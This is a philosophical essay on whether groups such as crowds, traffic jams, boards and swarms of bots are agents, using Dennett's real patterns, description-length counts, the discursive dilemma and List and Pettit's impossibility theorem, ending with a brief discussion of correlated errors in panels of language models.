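The cheapness objection has most of its force when the test for agency is whether treating something as an agent is useful, since lightning passes that test. Sceptics who say that one could always predict a group from full knowledge of its members rely on a test of indispensability, which people would fail too. Only the third test, whether treating something as an agent works better than the available alternatives, separates the chess computer from the thermostat. List's argument from social science can show, at most, that firms and states pass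 this third test. He calls ascriptions of agency to them indispensable, but economists may treat firms as agents only because they have found no better method.

### The member-level baseline

To show that a group of people is an agent, the intentional stance towards the group usually has to predict better than the intentional stance towards its members. The fact that no physicist could predict a crowd from its particles doesn't help to show that the crowd is an agent, because nobody would try to predict it that way.

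To work out the member-level baseline, an observer may ascribe any beliefs and desires to the members, including beliefs about one another, but none to the group. This changes how Bennett's condition applies to groups. If the members' desires already unify many different episodes, those episodes don't count as disparate, even if a desire of the crowd also seems to unify them.

Searle's example of people in a park shows how to use the baseline. Suppose thirty people are scattered over the grass when it starts to rain, and an observer wants to predict where they will be in five minutes. If she treats them as a single agent, she may assume that the crowd wants to stay dry and believes the shelter in the middle of the park is the nearest dry place. She will then predict that it will gather there.

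To find the baseline, she takes the intentional stance towards each person. Each wants to stay dry and can see the shelter, so each will run to it. She also has to allow for interactions between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that people tend not to run into one another, but she can predict this from each person's wish to avoid a collision.

If the question is only where most of the people will be, the two methods do equally well. That is enough to reject the ascription to the crowd because it adds no predictive power, which was Dennett's reason for rejecting the ascription to the lectern. On more detailed questions the baseline does better. Suppose four of the thirty have umbrellas and two have left their cars closer than the shelter. The observer can then predict that 24 people will be in the shelter, four on the grass and two in their cars. She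 couldn't predict this split from the crowd's desire to stay dry. She could add that the crowd is ambivalent about getting wet, but she would be choosing its attitudes to fit a result she had already worked out from the members.

A full comparison would also measure compression gain by counting the length of each description. Here the baseline description is hardly longer, because one sentence about what people want in the rain covers nearly everyone.

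Searle contrasted this case with an outdoor ballet whose dancers converge on one spot with exactly the same movements. Each dancer runs because it is her part in something they are doing together, and she would presumably keep going if the rain stopped. Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, held that nobody can analyse such behaviour as a mere sum of individual intentional behaviour. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, argued that the concepts we already use for individual action are enough to understand what the dancers intend. But both located these intentions in the individual dancers, so the observer can include them in the baseline, and dancing together isn't enough for the company to beat it.

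It is fairest to fix what the observer knows about the members first, and then let both methods use all of it. The pilot above the motorway knows that drivers want to keep moving and that they brake when the car in front brakes. This general knowledge belongs in the baseline. The housing cooperative's new accountant likewise knows that residents want affordable homes, and that some people hate debt while others will happily borrow for a new roof. She can't predict from this how they will vote on the next loan, but she can from the cooperative's long-standing policy. On her information, the ascription to the cooperative predicts better than the baseline.

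A researcher who had interviewed every resident might predict the vote without mentioning the cooperative's policy. The cooperative would then seem to be an agent for the accountant but not for the researcher, a result Dennett found intolerable in the case of the space probe. An interpretivist can use Dennett's answer to Nozick here. If the residents changed, the accountant's prediction would still hold, but the researcher would have to start her interviews again. A traffic jam also persists when its drivers change, but the pilot needs to know only how drivers in general behave to predict that.

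## Real patterns and what compression shows about traffic jams

To compare a description of a group with a description of its members, an observer needs to measure how much each one predicts and how long it is. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, suggested counting the bits (zeros and ones) that one person would have to send another so that the second could reconstruct some data. The data contain a *real pattern* if some description of them is shorter than a complete listing. Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real in this sense, as patterns in what people do.

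### Six frames of dots

Dennett used one program to print six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that each frame would show five black bars. Dennett called this pattern *bar code*. He let random noise interfere with the printing, more in some frames than in others. The bars in frame D are almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and in F nobody can see any bars.

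The simplest way to send a frame is as a *bit map*, which lists every dot and takes 900 bits. This works for any frame, with or without a pattern. Frame D also has a much shorter description: ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. For F the same recipe takes slightly more than 900 bits, because the sender has to describe the bars and then list all the exceptions that erase them. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

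Naming the frames and sending only the letter F would not shorten the message. A general system needs a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and there are so many of these that the names would have to be 900 bits long.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his predictions take much more calculation. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real. By the same reasoning, an accurate description of a crowd's members doesn't make a rough description of the crowd unreal. But many descriptions of the same data can be more compact than the bit map, so meeting that standard is a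 weak achievement.

### Bits for the model and bits for its errors

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, restates the idea in terms of total description length, or TDL:

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to recover the data D once the receiver has the model. In practice, the second term is the number of bits used to correct the model's errors. The best model has the lowest total of L(M) and L(D|M).

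Gładziejewski's example is the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits to state, if we ignore the instruction to repeat, but gets ten digits wrong. At one bit per error, the total is 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits and makes no errors. The middle model wins because it is neither too crude nor too detailed. (Repeating 01101110 twice does better still, at 8 bits with no errors.)

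One bit per error is a simplification, because the sender also has to indicate where the errors are. If errors fall at random on a fraction *e* of the entries, the most efficient code needs on average

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits per entry. In a frame of 900 dots, the corrections therefore cost about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 730 bits if 25% are wrong, and the full 900 if half are wrong. It matters that the code is efficient. If we listed each wrong dot by its number, as in the recipe for frame D, each would cost about 10 bits. A frame with 225 wrong dots would then need about 2,250 bits, and we would conclude that it contained no pattern, although anyone can see the bars.

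There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a string. So when someone claims that ascribing beliefs to a group saves bits, the claim holds only against the rival descriptions people have tried. Someone may later find a shorter description of the members.

### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett's second example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, is closer to the case of groups. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

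Some arrangements of cells are easy to track without applying the rule to each cell. Five cells in the right shape form a *glider*, which travels diagonally across the grid even though no cell moves. Another arrangement, an *eater*, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a collision at a glance, with a small risk of error because stray debris may break up a glider before it arrives.

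In principle, someone could build a universal computer out of such parts and program it to play chess. A version that could also reproduce itself would need about 10¹³ cells and would be three kilometres across on a screen with one-millimetre pixels. An observer who realised that the dots were playing chess could work out White's best move in her head, and so predict roughly which gliders would appear next. Otherwise she would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

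Her savings here differ somewhat from the bits she saved with the frames. If she already has the starting grid and the rule, a chess interpretation can't shorten her description of later ticks, because the grid and the rule already determine them. But it saves her the computation, and it lets her make predictions from the position on the board without knowing the grid. So when we count bits, we have to specify what the observer starts with.

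The chess player in the Game of Life is a collective whose members have no beliefs, and Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards it. The glider is just as real a pattern, but we can predict its path without ascribing beliefs or desires to it. So a collective can be a real pattern without being an agent.

### Ross, Millhouse and the worry that every pattern is real

The philosopher Don Ross turned Dennett's remarks into a definition, which Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, quotes. Ross gives two conditions for a real pattern:

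1. It is *projectible* from at least one physically possible perspective. This means that someone who finds it in some data can use it to make predictions about further data.
2. It encodes information about some structure more efficiently than a bit map would, and from at least one of those perspectives there is some aspect of the structure that nobody can track without that encoding.

The second half of condition 2 excludes redundant redescriptions. If an observer can track everything about a glider from its position and direction, the claim that it wants to reach the corner adds nothing, even though it agrees with what happens. Ross and James Ladyman later tightened the definition. McAllister (2026) reports in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that, on their version, a candidate pattern is not real if a physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower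 *logical depth*. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to rebuild data from a very short description.

McAllister argues that neither projectibility nor economy can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, called noise. The amount of noise determines which pattern gives the shortest description. Suppose a genuine cause produces the pattern that compresses one set of data best. If we changed the other causes at work, noise could swamp that pattern, and a pattern with no cause behind it could compress the new data better. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

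If McAllister is right that all patterns exist, calling something a real pattern excludes nothing, and an interpretivist can't answer the cheapness objection by saying that agents are real patterns. Replying to a related complaint in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) says she thinks critics who invent perverse patterns misunderstand the bare definition, which isn't meant to decide which examples are worth taking seriously. An interpretivist can accept both claims. To show that a group has beliefs, the interpretivist needs only to compare two descriptions of the same data. But McAllister's point about noise is still a problem, because ascribing attitudes to a group might save many bits in one period and none in the next.

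Tyler Millhouse has two objections to Dennett's use of compression. Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed version of fine-grained data, but Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) that the practice of data scientists undermines this reading. The chess example already gives some reason to doubt it. We can get a picture back from a compressed image file, but nobody could recover ten trillion cells from knowing only that White is about to take a rook.

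Millhouse's other objection is that compressibility leaves out the work of interpretation, according to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute. He therefore proposed a stricter criterion in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program can translate the system's states into the states the pattern requires.

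Someone could defend the claim that leaves blowing about in a yard are playing chess by writing a codebook that assigns a legal move to each arrangement of leaves. But the codebook would have to be about as long as the record of the game. For the chess player in the Game of Life, one fixed scheme translates streams of gliders into moves, and it keeps working in later games.

Millhouse's criterion is good at excluding contrived interpretations like the one of the leaves, but it seems less effective against simplistic ones. A very short program could translate "cars are leaving the front of the jam" into "the jam believes it is losing cars". To exclude that belief, we have to ask what it adds to the description of the traffic.

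### Twenty-two cars on a ring

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues published an experiment that produced a traffic jam without any obstruction. According to the Institute of Physics' press release, *An accident?* (2008), they put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small changes of speed built up as they passed from car to car, until some cars briefly came to a standstill. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* (2008) adds that other drivers sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front.

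The jam took about five minutes to form according to Sugiyama's 2014 slides, *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles*, and roughly ten according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009). It then travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h while every car in it drove forwards. At that speed, it would return to the same spot about every 41 seconds. Jams on city motorways in Tokyo move backwards at the same speed.

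The group later repeated the experiment in an indoor baseball stadium (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues 2013, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*). They used a ring 314 metres round and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. The first day's results were of little use because the drivers were too cautious. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, while jams formed in sessions with 28 to 34. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved against the direction of traffic at about 20 km/h.

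A laser scanner recorded the cars' positions five times a second, to within 16 centimetres. The researchers analysed ten minutes of that session, or 90,000 positions. Each position on the ring takes about 11 bits, so a full listing would need roughly a million bits. It takes only a few dozen bits to state where the jam is now, how long it is and that it moves back at 20 km/h, and an observer who knows this can predict which cars will be slow at almost any moment. These predictions don't give her the exact position of each car, but they greatly reduce the number of bits needed to correct a model in which every car drives steadily at the average speed.

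The jam is therefore a real pattern, much like a glider in the Game of Life. An observer can follow it without following any of the cars in it. It also meets Ross's conditions from the viewpoint of a pilot who can see dense and sparse stretches of road but can't measure each car's speed.

### Does the jam want to move backwards?

Suppose the pilot adds "the jam wants to move backwards" to her description of the wave. The description already included the wave's direction, so her predictions stay the same, and so do the errors she has to correct. L(D|M) is therefore unchanged, while L(M) increases by the length of the added words, which is 248 bits at eight bits a character.

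If she instead replaces the wave description with a desire, she still has to state how fast the jam wants to go, and "wants to move backwards at 20 km/h" contains the wave description with an extra verb.

Saying that the jam wants to survive does even worse, because we would then expect it to last. In one of the stadium sessions with 34 cars, jams appeared and disappeared. To fit this, we would have to add that the jam sometimes stops wanting to survive, and list each time this happened.

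The best description of the drivers explains much more. In Sugiyama's *optimal velocity model*, each driver has a preferred speed V that depends on the gap to the car in front, and accelerates or brakes towards it:

acceleration = *a* × (V(gap) − current speed)

The number *a* measures how quickly drivers adjust. Steady traffic is unstable when *a* < 2V′(*b*), where *b* is the average gap and V′(*b*) is how much faster drivers want to go for each extra metre of gap. Drivers then adjust too slowly for how strongly their desired speed depends on the gap. When one brakes slightly, the next brakes late and therefore harder, and so on down the line. Sugiyama simulated 22 cars following this model on a 230-metre ring to compare them with the real cars.

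The direction and speed of the jam also follow from what the drivers do. If a stationary car takes up seven metres of road, and each driver pulls away a second and a quarter after the driver in front, the front of the jam moves backwards seven metres every second and a quarter, or about 20 km/h. On the A9 motorway near Munich, jams move backwards at about 15 km/h, and the driver-level model in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reproduces that speed too.

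Such models even work on new roads. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) fitted a model of drivers to data from the 230-metre ring and then applied it to the stadium. In the simulation, lasting jams began with 27 cars, within the 25 to 28 range where Tadaki and colleagues had placed the threshold. A single computer-controlled car dissolved the wave in the simulation, and also on a real track in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Nobody could have predicted the threshold or the effect of the controlled car by assuming that a jam wants to survive.

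Jams form at random moments, and small errors about each driver would soon spoil a car-by-car forecast. Once a jam exists, a pilot who wants to know where it will be in five minutes does better to track the wave than to simulate every driver. Her description of the wave then beats the best prediction she can make from the drivers, but the wave is still not an agent. An interpretivist therefore needs a stricter test than the member-level baseline. Ascribing attitudes to a collective must also save bits over describing it without attitudes, in terms such as a wave's position and speed.

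### A hundred bots and a public signal

We can count the bits exactly when programs make simple choices. Suppose 100 bots each choose A or B in each of 50 rounds. Listing all their choices takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 bits.

In the first version, a public signal shows A or B at the start of every round, and each bot copies it with a 5% chance of error. An observer who can see the signal only has to record the errors. H(0.05) is about 0.286, so recording them takes 5,000 × 0.286, or about 1,432 bits. The model saves more than two thirds of the bits in the full listing, so the bots' choices contain a real pattern.

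Now suppose she says that the swarm wants to match the signal. She still expects the same choices and has the same 1,432 bits of errors to correct. A group-level description could help only if the errors were related, for example if bots tended to err together, but in this version each bot errs independently.

The result is different for an observer who can't see the signal. If the signal is as likely to show A as B, each bot on its own seems to choose at random, and a model of independent bots needs the full 5,000 bits. If she instead records one "decision of the swarm" per round, using 50 bits in all, and then corrects the errors, the total is 1,482 bits. The 3,518 bits she saves are evidence that the bots' choices have a common source, but not that this source is a group mind, because she could get the same total by supposing that each bot copies a signal she can't see.

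### Exactly sixty A's

In the second version there is no signal. In every round exactly 60 of the 100 bots choose A, but which 60 varies at random. An observer who treats the bots as independent will say that each chooses A with probability 0.6. H(0.6) is about 0.971, so her description takes about 4,855 bits.

An observer who knows that the total is always 60 needs only to say which 60 bots chose A. There are 100!/(60! × 40!) possibilities, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸, and picking out one takes about 93.5 bits. Over 50 rounds this comes to 4,674 bits, 181 fewer than the first observer needs.

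The first observer needs these 181 bits because the total keeps surprising her. If the bots were independent, exactly 60 would choose A in only about 8% of rounds. Reporting a result with that probability takes about 3.6 bits, and she has to report it 50 times.

The gain need not be credited to the group, even though no single bot has a total, because a model of the members may include their interactions. Suppose there are 60 places at A and 40 at B, and the bots take places one after another. The first bot chooses A with probability 60/100. The second chooses A with probability 59/99 if the first did, and 60/99 if it didn't. Multiplying these probabilities for all 100 bots gives every possible selection of 60 the same probability, one in 1.4 × 10²⁸, so each round again takes 93.5 bits to describe.

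| Description | Bits over 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Complete listing | 5,000 |
| Independent bots, each choosing A with probability 0.6 | 4,855 |
| Group total of 60 | 4,674 |
| Bots taking places from a shared stock | 4,674 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to state each short model. The shared stock removes the whole gain of 181 bits. The member-level baseline can include the number of places left because it excludes only the group's attitudes, and this number is not an attitude, even though it is, as a defender of group agency might object, a fact about the group.

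The interactions could be much harder to describe. Suppose the bots decide who takes A through a long exchange of private messages, and the rules of this exchange take 2,000 bits to write down. If an observer can use the rules only to work out that the total will be 60, she should ignore them, because stating the total directly is nearly 2,000 bits shorter. If she can also use them to work out which bots will take A, she has no errors left to correct. Her description is then 2,000 bits long, compared with 4,674, and it would have been shorter after only 22 rounds. Whether the group-level description is shorter can therefore depend on how long she watches and whether she cares which bots choose A.

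Even where the group-level description is better, it need not mention a belief. A cinema with 60 seats may sell out every night to a different audience. Anyone who modelled the filmgoers as independent would be surprised by the constant attendance, but nobody would explain it by what the audience believes, because the number of seats limits the total. Similarly, once 57 bots have chosen A, we can predict from the running count that three more will, just as we could predict the thermostat's behaviour from its switch. We don't need to add that the swarm wants 60 A's and believes that three are still missing.

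Ascribing a belief to the swarm would start to save bits if that one belief helped predict many different things. Suppose the bots sell umbrellas, and the number choosing A rises to 70 whenever rain is likely. Some bots read forecasts, others track cancelled picnics or sales of wellington boots, and none has more than a fragment of the evidence. When rain is likely, the swarm also raises its prices and orders more stock. "The swarm believes it will rain" could then replace many separate rules, as one belief did for Dennett's improved thermostat. An observer would still have to compare this description with one in which every bot passes on what it has learned and acts on what it hears.

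## Rationality as a constraint on groups

Saying that the swarm of umbrella sellers believes it will rain helps an observer only if the swarm acts sensibly on that belief in many different situations. Some defenders of group agency make this their main answer to the cheapness objection. They argue that an agent has to be at least fairly rational and that few collectives are.

A *rationality constraint* is a requirement that a system's attitudes fit the facts, one another and its actions. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit give a standard for each. For example, if the board of a housing cooperative believes that its roof is sound, the *attitude-to-fact* standard requires it to drop this belief when water comes through the ceiling. The *attitude-to-attitude* standard requires it not to believe also that the roof is about to collapse. The *attitude-to-action* standard requires the board to do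 something about the roof if it wants a dry building and believes the roof is leaking.

Pettit argued in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) that groups don't have this kind of rationality automatically. To construct a group that is as rational as any agent must be, individuals have to give it an identity and integrity of its own. The group agents he recognises can make contracts and commitments with others, as people can. Nobody could rely on a contract with a board that decided each month's question without regard to its earlier decisions. So the members need a way to keep the group's judgments consistent, which a crowd or a traffic jam lacks.

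It may seem that rational members would be enough. A puzzle about voting shows that they aren't.

### Three consistent members, one inconsistent board

The board has three members, A, B and C, who vote on three propositions:

- *p*: The roof will leak this winter.
- *If p then q*: If the roof will leak this winter, the cooperative must repair it now.
- *q*: The cooperative must repair the roof now.

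A accepts all three. B expects leaks but thinks buckets will do until spring. C thinks the roof will hold, though he agrees that a leaking roof would need repairing at once.

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, uses this pattern of votes to introduce the *discursive dilemma*. Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects what follows from them. This can happen because A and B accept *p*, while A and C accept the conditional, so only A accepts both. The members can't always let the majority settle every question and also keep the board consistent.

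Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) adds a more striking case. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition passes by two votes to one.

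The votes can happen months apart. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by a majority. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If its members ignore the earlier promises when they vote, they may commit the party to a budget that doesn't add up.

Voting does not usually produce such conflicts. A member can answer the three questions about the roof consistently in four ways. (The fourth is that the roof will hold but needs repairing anyway, perhaps because the insurer insists.) If each member picked one of the four at random, the majority would be inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. So a board with no safeguards would usually look rational, and an observer who saw only one or two of its decisions would learn little about whether it had safeguards.

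### The impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered every procedure that turns members' judgments into judgments of the group, and asked whether any could meet four conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
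2. **Anonymity.** It gives every member's judgments equal weight, so it doesn't matter who holds which view.
3. **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
4. **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and the group accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.

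No procedure meets all four if the group has at least two members and the agenda contains two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the denial of that conjunction.

The roof votes are enough to prove this for a board of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two members accept *p*, two accept the conditional, and two accept "not *q*", so the board must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the roof won't leak, that the conditional is false and that the cooperative must repair the roof now. But in standard logic a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second false, so the board contradicts itself again.

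A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions. If A decides everything, the board will be consistent, but her colleagues' votes won't count. The board could also require more than two thirds of the votes before it accepts anything. Then it can never accept *p*, the conditional and "not *q*" together. Accepting all three would take more than two votes per member on average, and a consistent member can accept at most two of them. With three members, though, this rule requires unanimity, and the board would have no view about the roof.

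In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) gave up universal domain instead. He showed that the paradox disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. If their number is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so it is as consistent as she is. A, B and C can't form such a line, because each is alone against the other two on one proposition and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

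List's theorem is awkward for anyone who wants to use consistency as a test of group agency, because like-minded people can produce consistent majorities without any organisation. If everyone in a stadium has the same consistent opinions about the exits, the opinions attributed to the crowd will be consistent too.

### Letting the premises decide

When members disagree as A, B and C do, a *premise-based procedure* restores consistency. The board votes on *p* and on the conditional, accepts both, and deduces *q* without a vote. This violates systematicity because the board treats *q* differently from the premises. In a *conclusion-based procedure*, the board votes only on *q*. It then rejects *q* and needs a further rule to decide which premise to give up. The members can also talk until they agree which majority to overturn, instead of using a mechanical rule.

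Under the premise-based procedure, the board adopts a set of judgments that only A holds. In the company with the dangerous machine, the same procedure would commit the employees to a sacrifice they all oppose. In their later book, List and Pettit took such results to show that a group has a "surprising degree of autonomy" from its members.

This gives the reply some force against the easy cases. Nobody in the stadium crowd compares what the crowd "believed" a minute ago with what it "believes" now. The ticket bots may behave as if demand were falling on one page of the site and rising on another, but no bot would detect the conflict or respond to it.

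Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) raised a puzzle about how a group could ever reach this stage. Pettit says that individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason together at the level of the group, but it is hard to see how a collection could do that unless it was already an agent. One answer is that A, B and C can each agree to a voting rule as individuals, just as villagers can agree to dig a well. The puzzle is less pressing for interpretivists, who hold that a group needn't do anything in particular to become an agent, as long as its behaviour comes to fit the right pattern.

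### A rational lectern and an irrational firm

The standards exclude little if the interpreter may choose the attitudes. Dennett's lectern meets all three perfectly if it is assigned a true belief about where it is and a desire to stay there. The traffic jam that "believes it is losing cars" meets the second standard just as easily, because a thing with only one belief can hardly contradict itself.

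So the interpreter has to settle what the group's attitudes are before she sees the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and there must be enough attitudes, connected closely enough, that the group could fail to be consistent. The minutes of a board or the rulings of a court are good evidence for settling the attitudes in advance. How easily the group could fail depends on the number of connected propositions. If an agenda has ten basic propositions and twenty compounds built from them, such as conditionals and conjunctions, the answers to the ten determine the answers to the twenty. Someone who answered all thirty questions by tossing a coin would be consistent about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). On the roof agenda, with two basic propositions and one compound, she would be consistent half the time. A court whose recorded rulings on thirty connected questions are consistent has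 passed a real test, one that is never applied to a traffic jam.

Firms often fail this test. For example, the sales department may promise delivery in May while the factory plans for July. If agency required complete consistency, such a firm wouldn't be an agent, and neither would the boy at Stich's lemonade stand. A defender can instead require only that the system tend to correct conflicts once they come to light. Pettit's emphasis on commitment suits this version, because a customer can point to the contract and ask which date the firm means, and a firm that wants to keep her business will resolve the conflict. The defender still has to say beforehand how much inconsistency is allowed and how quickly the group must correct it. Otherwise the defender can excuse any failure, which was Dennett's worry about chess with *k* illegal moves.

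The weaker requirement also admits some markets as agents, which most defenders want to avoid. A betting exchange might offer two tickets on a race, one that pays a dollar if Red wins and one that pays a dollar if Red loses. If both cost 60 cents, the market "believes" that Red will probably win and also that Red will probably lose. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20, pay out a dollar whatever happens, and keep the difference. Traders will do this until the two prices add up to a dollar. The exchange therefore corrects its inconsistencies faster than most boards do, and its prices also respond to facts about the horses. Yet even Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, accepts that talk about the attitudes of the bond market is metaphorical.

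The best reason to exclude the exchange is that it fails the standard for action. Its prices may work like beliefs, but it has no goal to pursue in light of them. An interpreter could say that it wants its odds to be accurate, but she would be choosing that desire to fit what the traders do anyway.

### Moen's case that group agents are useful fictions

Moen accepts the discursive dilemma but denies that a group which solves it has a mind of its own. He relies on a principle of parsimony, taken from Dennett, that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the beliefs and desires of A, B and C explain what the board does, we have no reason to attribute any to the board.

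He thinks they do explain it, because individuals can steer the outcome in two ways. Somebody has to set the agenda. If B sets it and cares most about avoiding the repair, she can put only *q* to the vote, and it will fail. If she cares more about getting the board to admit that the roof will leak, she can ask for votes on the premises instead.

An ordinary member can vote strategically. Under the premise-based procedure, B's honest vote for *p* helps bring about a repair that she opposes. If she cares mainly about the repair, she can claim that the roof will hold. Then *p* fails by two votes to one, and the board has no reason to repair anything. If she knows this and still votes honestly, Moen infers that she cares more about *p* than about *q*. He cites a well-known theorem that every non-dictatorial procedure with three or more possible outcomes can be manipulated in this or a similar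 way.

Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the group's judgments. Under either procedure, the board accepts the repair when B and C both care most about their premises and rejects it when both care most about the conclusion. But this holds only because he gives B and C the same kind of preference. If B cares most about *p* and C cares most about *q*, the outcome depends on the procedure. Under the premise-based procedure, B votes honestly and C votes against the conditional, so the board rejects the repair. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B has a reason to vote for *q*, since otherwise the board might give up *p*, and the repair passes with her vote and A's.

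That correction still doesn't show that the group has a mind, because Moen can say that the members' preferences and the voting rule together explain the outcome. A member-level baseline can include the rule, just as it could include the number of places left in the example of the hundred bots.

A more serious problem is that Moen often infers the preferences from the result. He says that we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction "whichever way it goes". An explanation that would have fitted either outcome didn't predict the one that occurred, which was also the problem with the lectern example. To do better than an observer who ascribes judgments to the board, Moen would have to find out what B and C care about before they vote. This is sometimes easy, and for a small board whose members have argued in public for years, it may be easier than working out what the board's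 past decisions imply.

Moen also describes a case in which the group fails the attitude-to-fact standard. All three members believe that the roof will leak, but B and C want above all to prevent the repair, so both vote against *p*. The board rejects a proposition that everyone on it believes. Its judgments are consistent, but an interpreter who assumed that the board believes the truths available to its members would predict its judgments wrongly. People, too, sometimes believe what suits them, so one such vote wouldn't disqualify a board as an agent. But if members regularly lied when they voted, nobody could predict the board's judgments without knowing what the members wanted.

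### Pettit's reply to fictionalism

Pettit distinguished three ways of treating group agents as fictions and rejected all of them. According to Moen, the first treats talk of a group's beliefs as a metaphor for its members' beliefs. The second goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group speaks only through a spokesperson or committee, and that in a committee the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. The third treats group agents as convenient assumptions in a model, like the states in theories of international relations.

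Pettit uses the discursive dilemma against Hobbes. A majority that accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but rejects *q* can't serve as anyone's consistent voice. The premise-based board raises a similar difficulty for the metaphor view, since "the board believes it must repair the roof" isn't shorthand for what most members believe. Both examples count against the claim that a group's attitudes are always a simple sum of its members' attitudes. They don't count against Moen, who never makes that claim and explains the board's judgment by what its members were trying to achieve.

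Pettit uses Dennett's criterion to argue against the third view, concluding that the agency of a group that meets the criterion is not fictional. This begs the question in a dispute about the cheapness objection, because the criterion is the objection's first premise.

Pettit's comparison with neurons is a better argument. A person can carry out the same intention with many different patterns of neural activity, and a board can hold to the same policy through many different combinations of members' opinions. In both cases an observer who looks only at the parts may miss what stays the same. Moen answers that board members, unlike neurons, scheme, but the force of this reply depends on whether they actually do. An outsider can rely on the board's record, as the cooperative's new accountant did, only as long as members apply the rule sincerely instead of voting strategically. Pettit may therefore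 be right about a court with firm habits of precedent, and Moen about a committee of rivals.

### Panels of language models

Researchers now often put a question to several language models, the programs behind chatbots, and combine the answers. They could easily give such a panel the three propositions about the roof, but recent studies have mostly used other kinds of tasks. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), for example, defines the task as finding the one correct answer to one problem. This tests whether a panel's answer is correct, but can't show whether its answers to connected questions are consistent with one another.

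The same paper describes a "confabulation consensus", in which many models converge on the same wrong answer by similar reasoning because they share training data or influence one another. If three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent. When they always err together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that, on panels of models that evaluate text, nine judges with correlated errors are worth about two independent ones.

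Models that agree this closely would seldom produce an inconsistent majority if each was consistent on its own. When most members of a panel hold exactly the same set of judgments, the majority view on each question comes from that set. Consistent answers from such a panel would be poor evidence of a group agent, for the same reason as in the like-minded crowd, and they might all be false.

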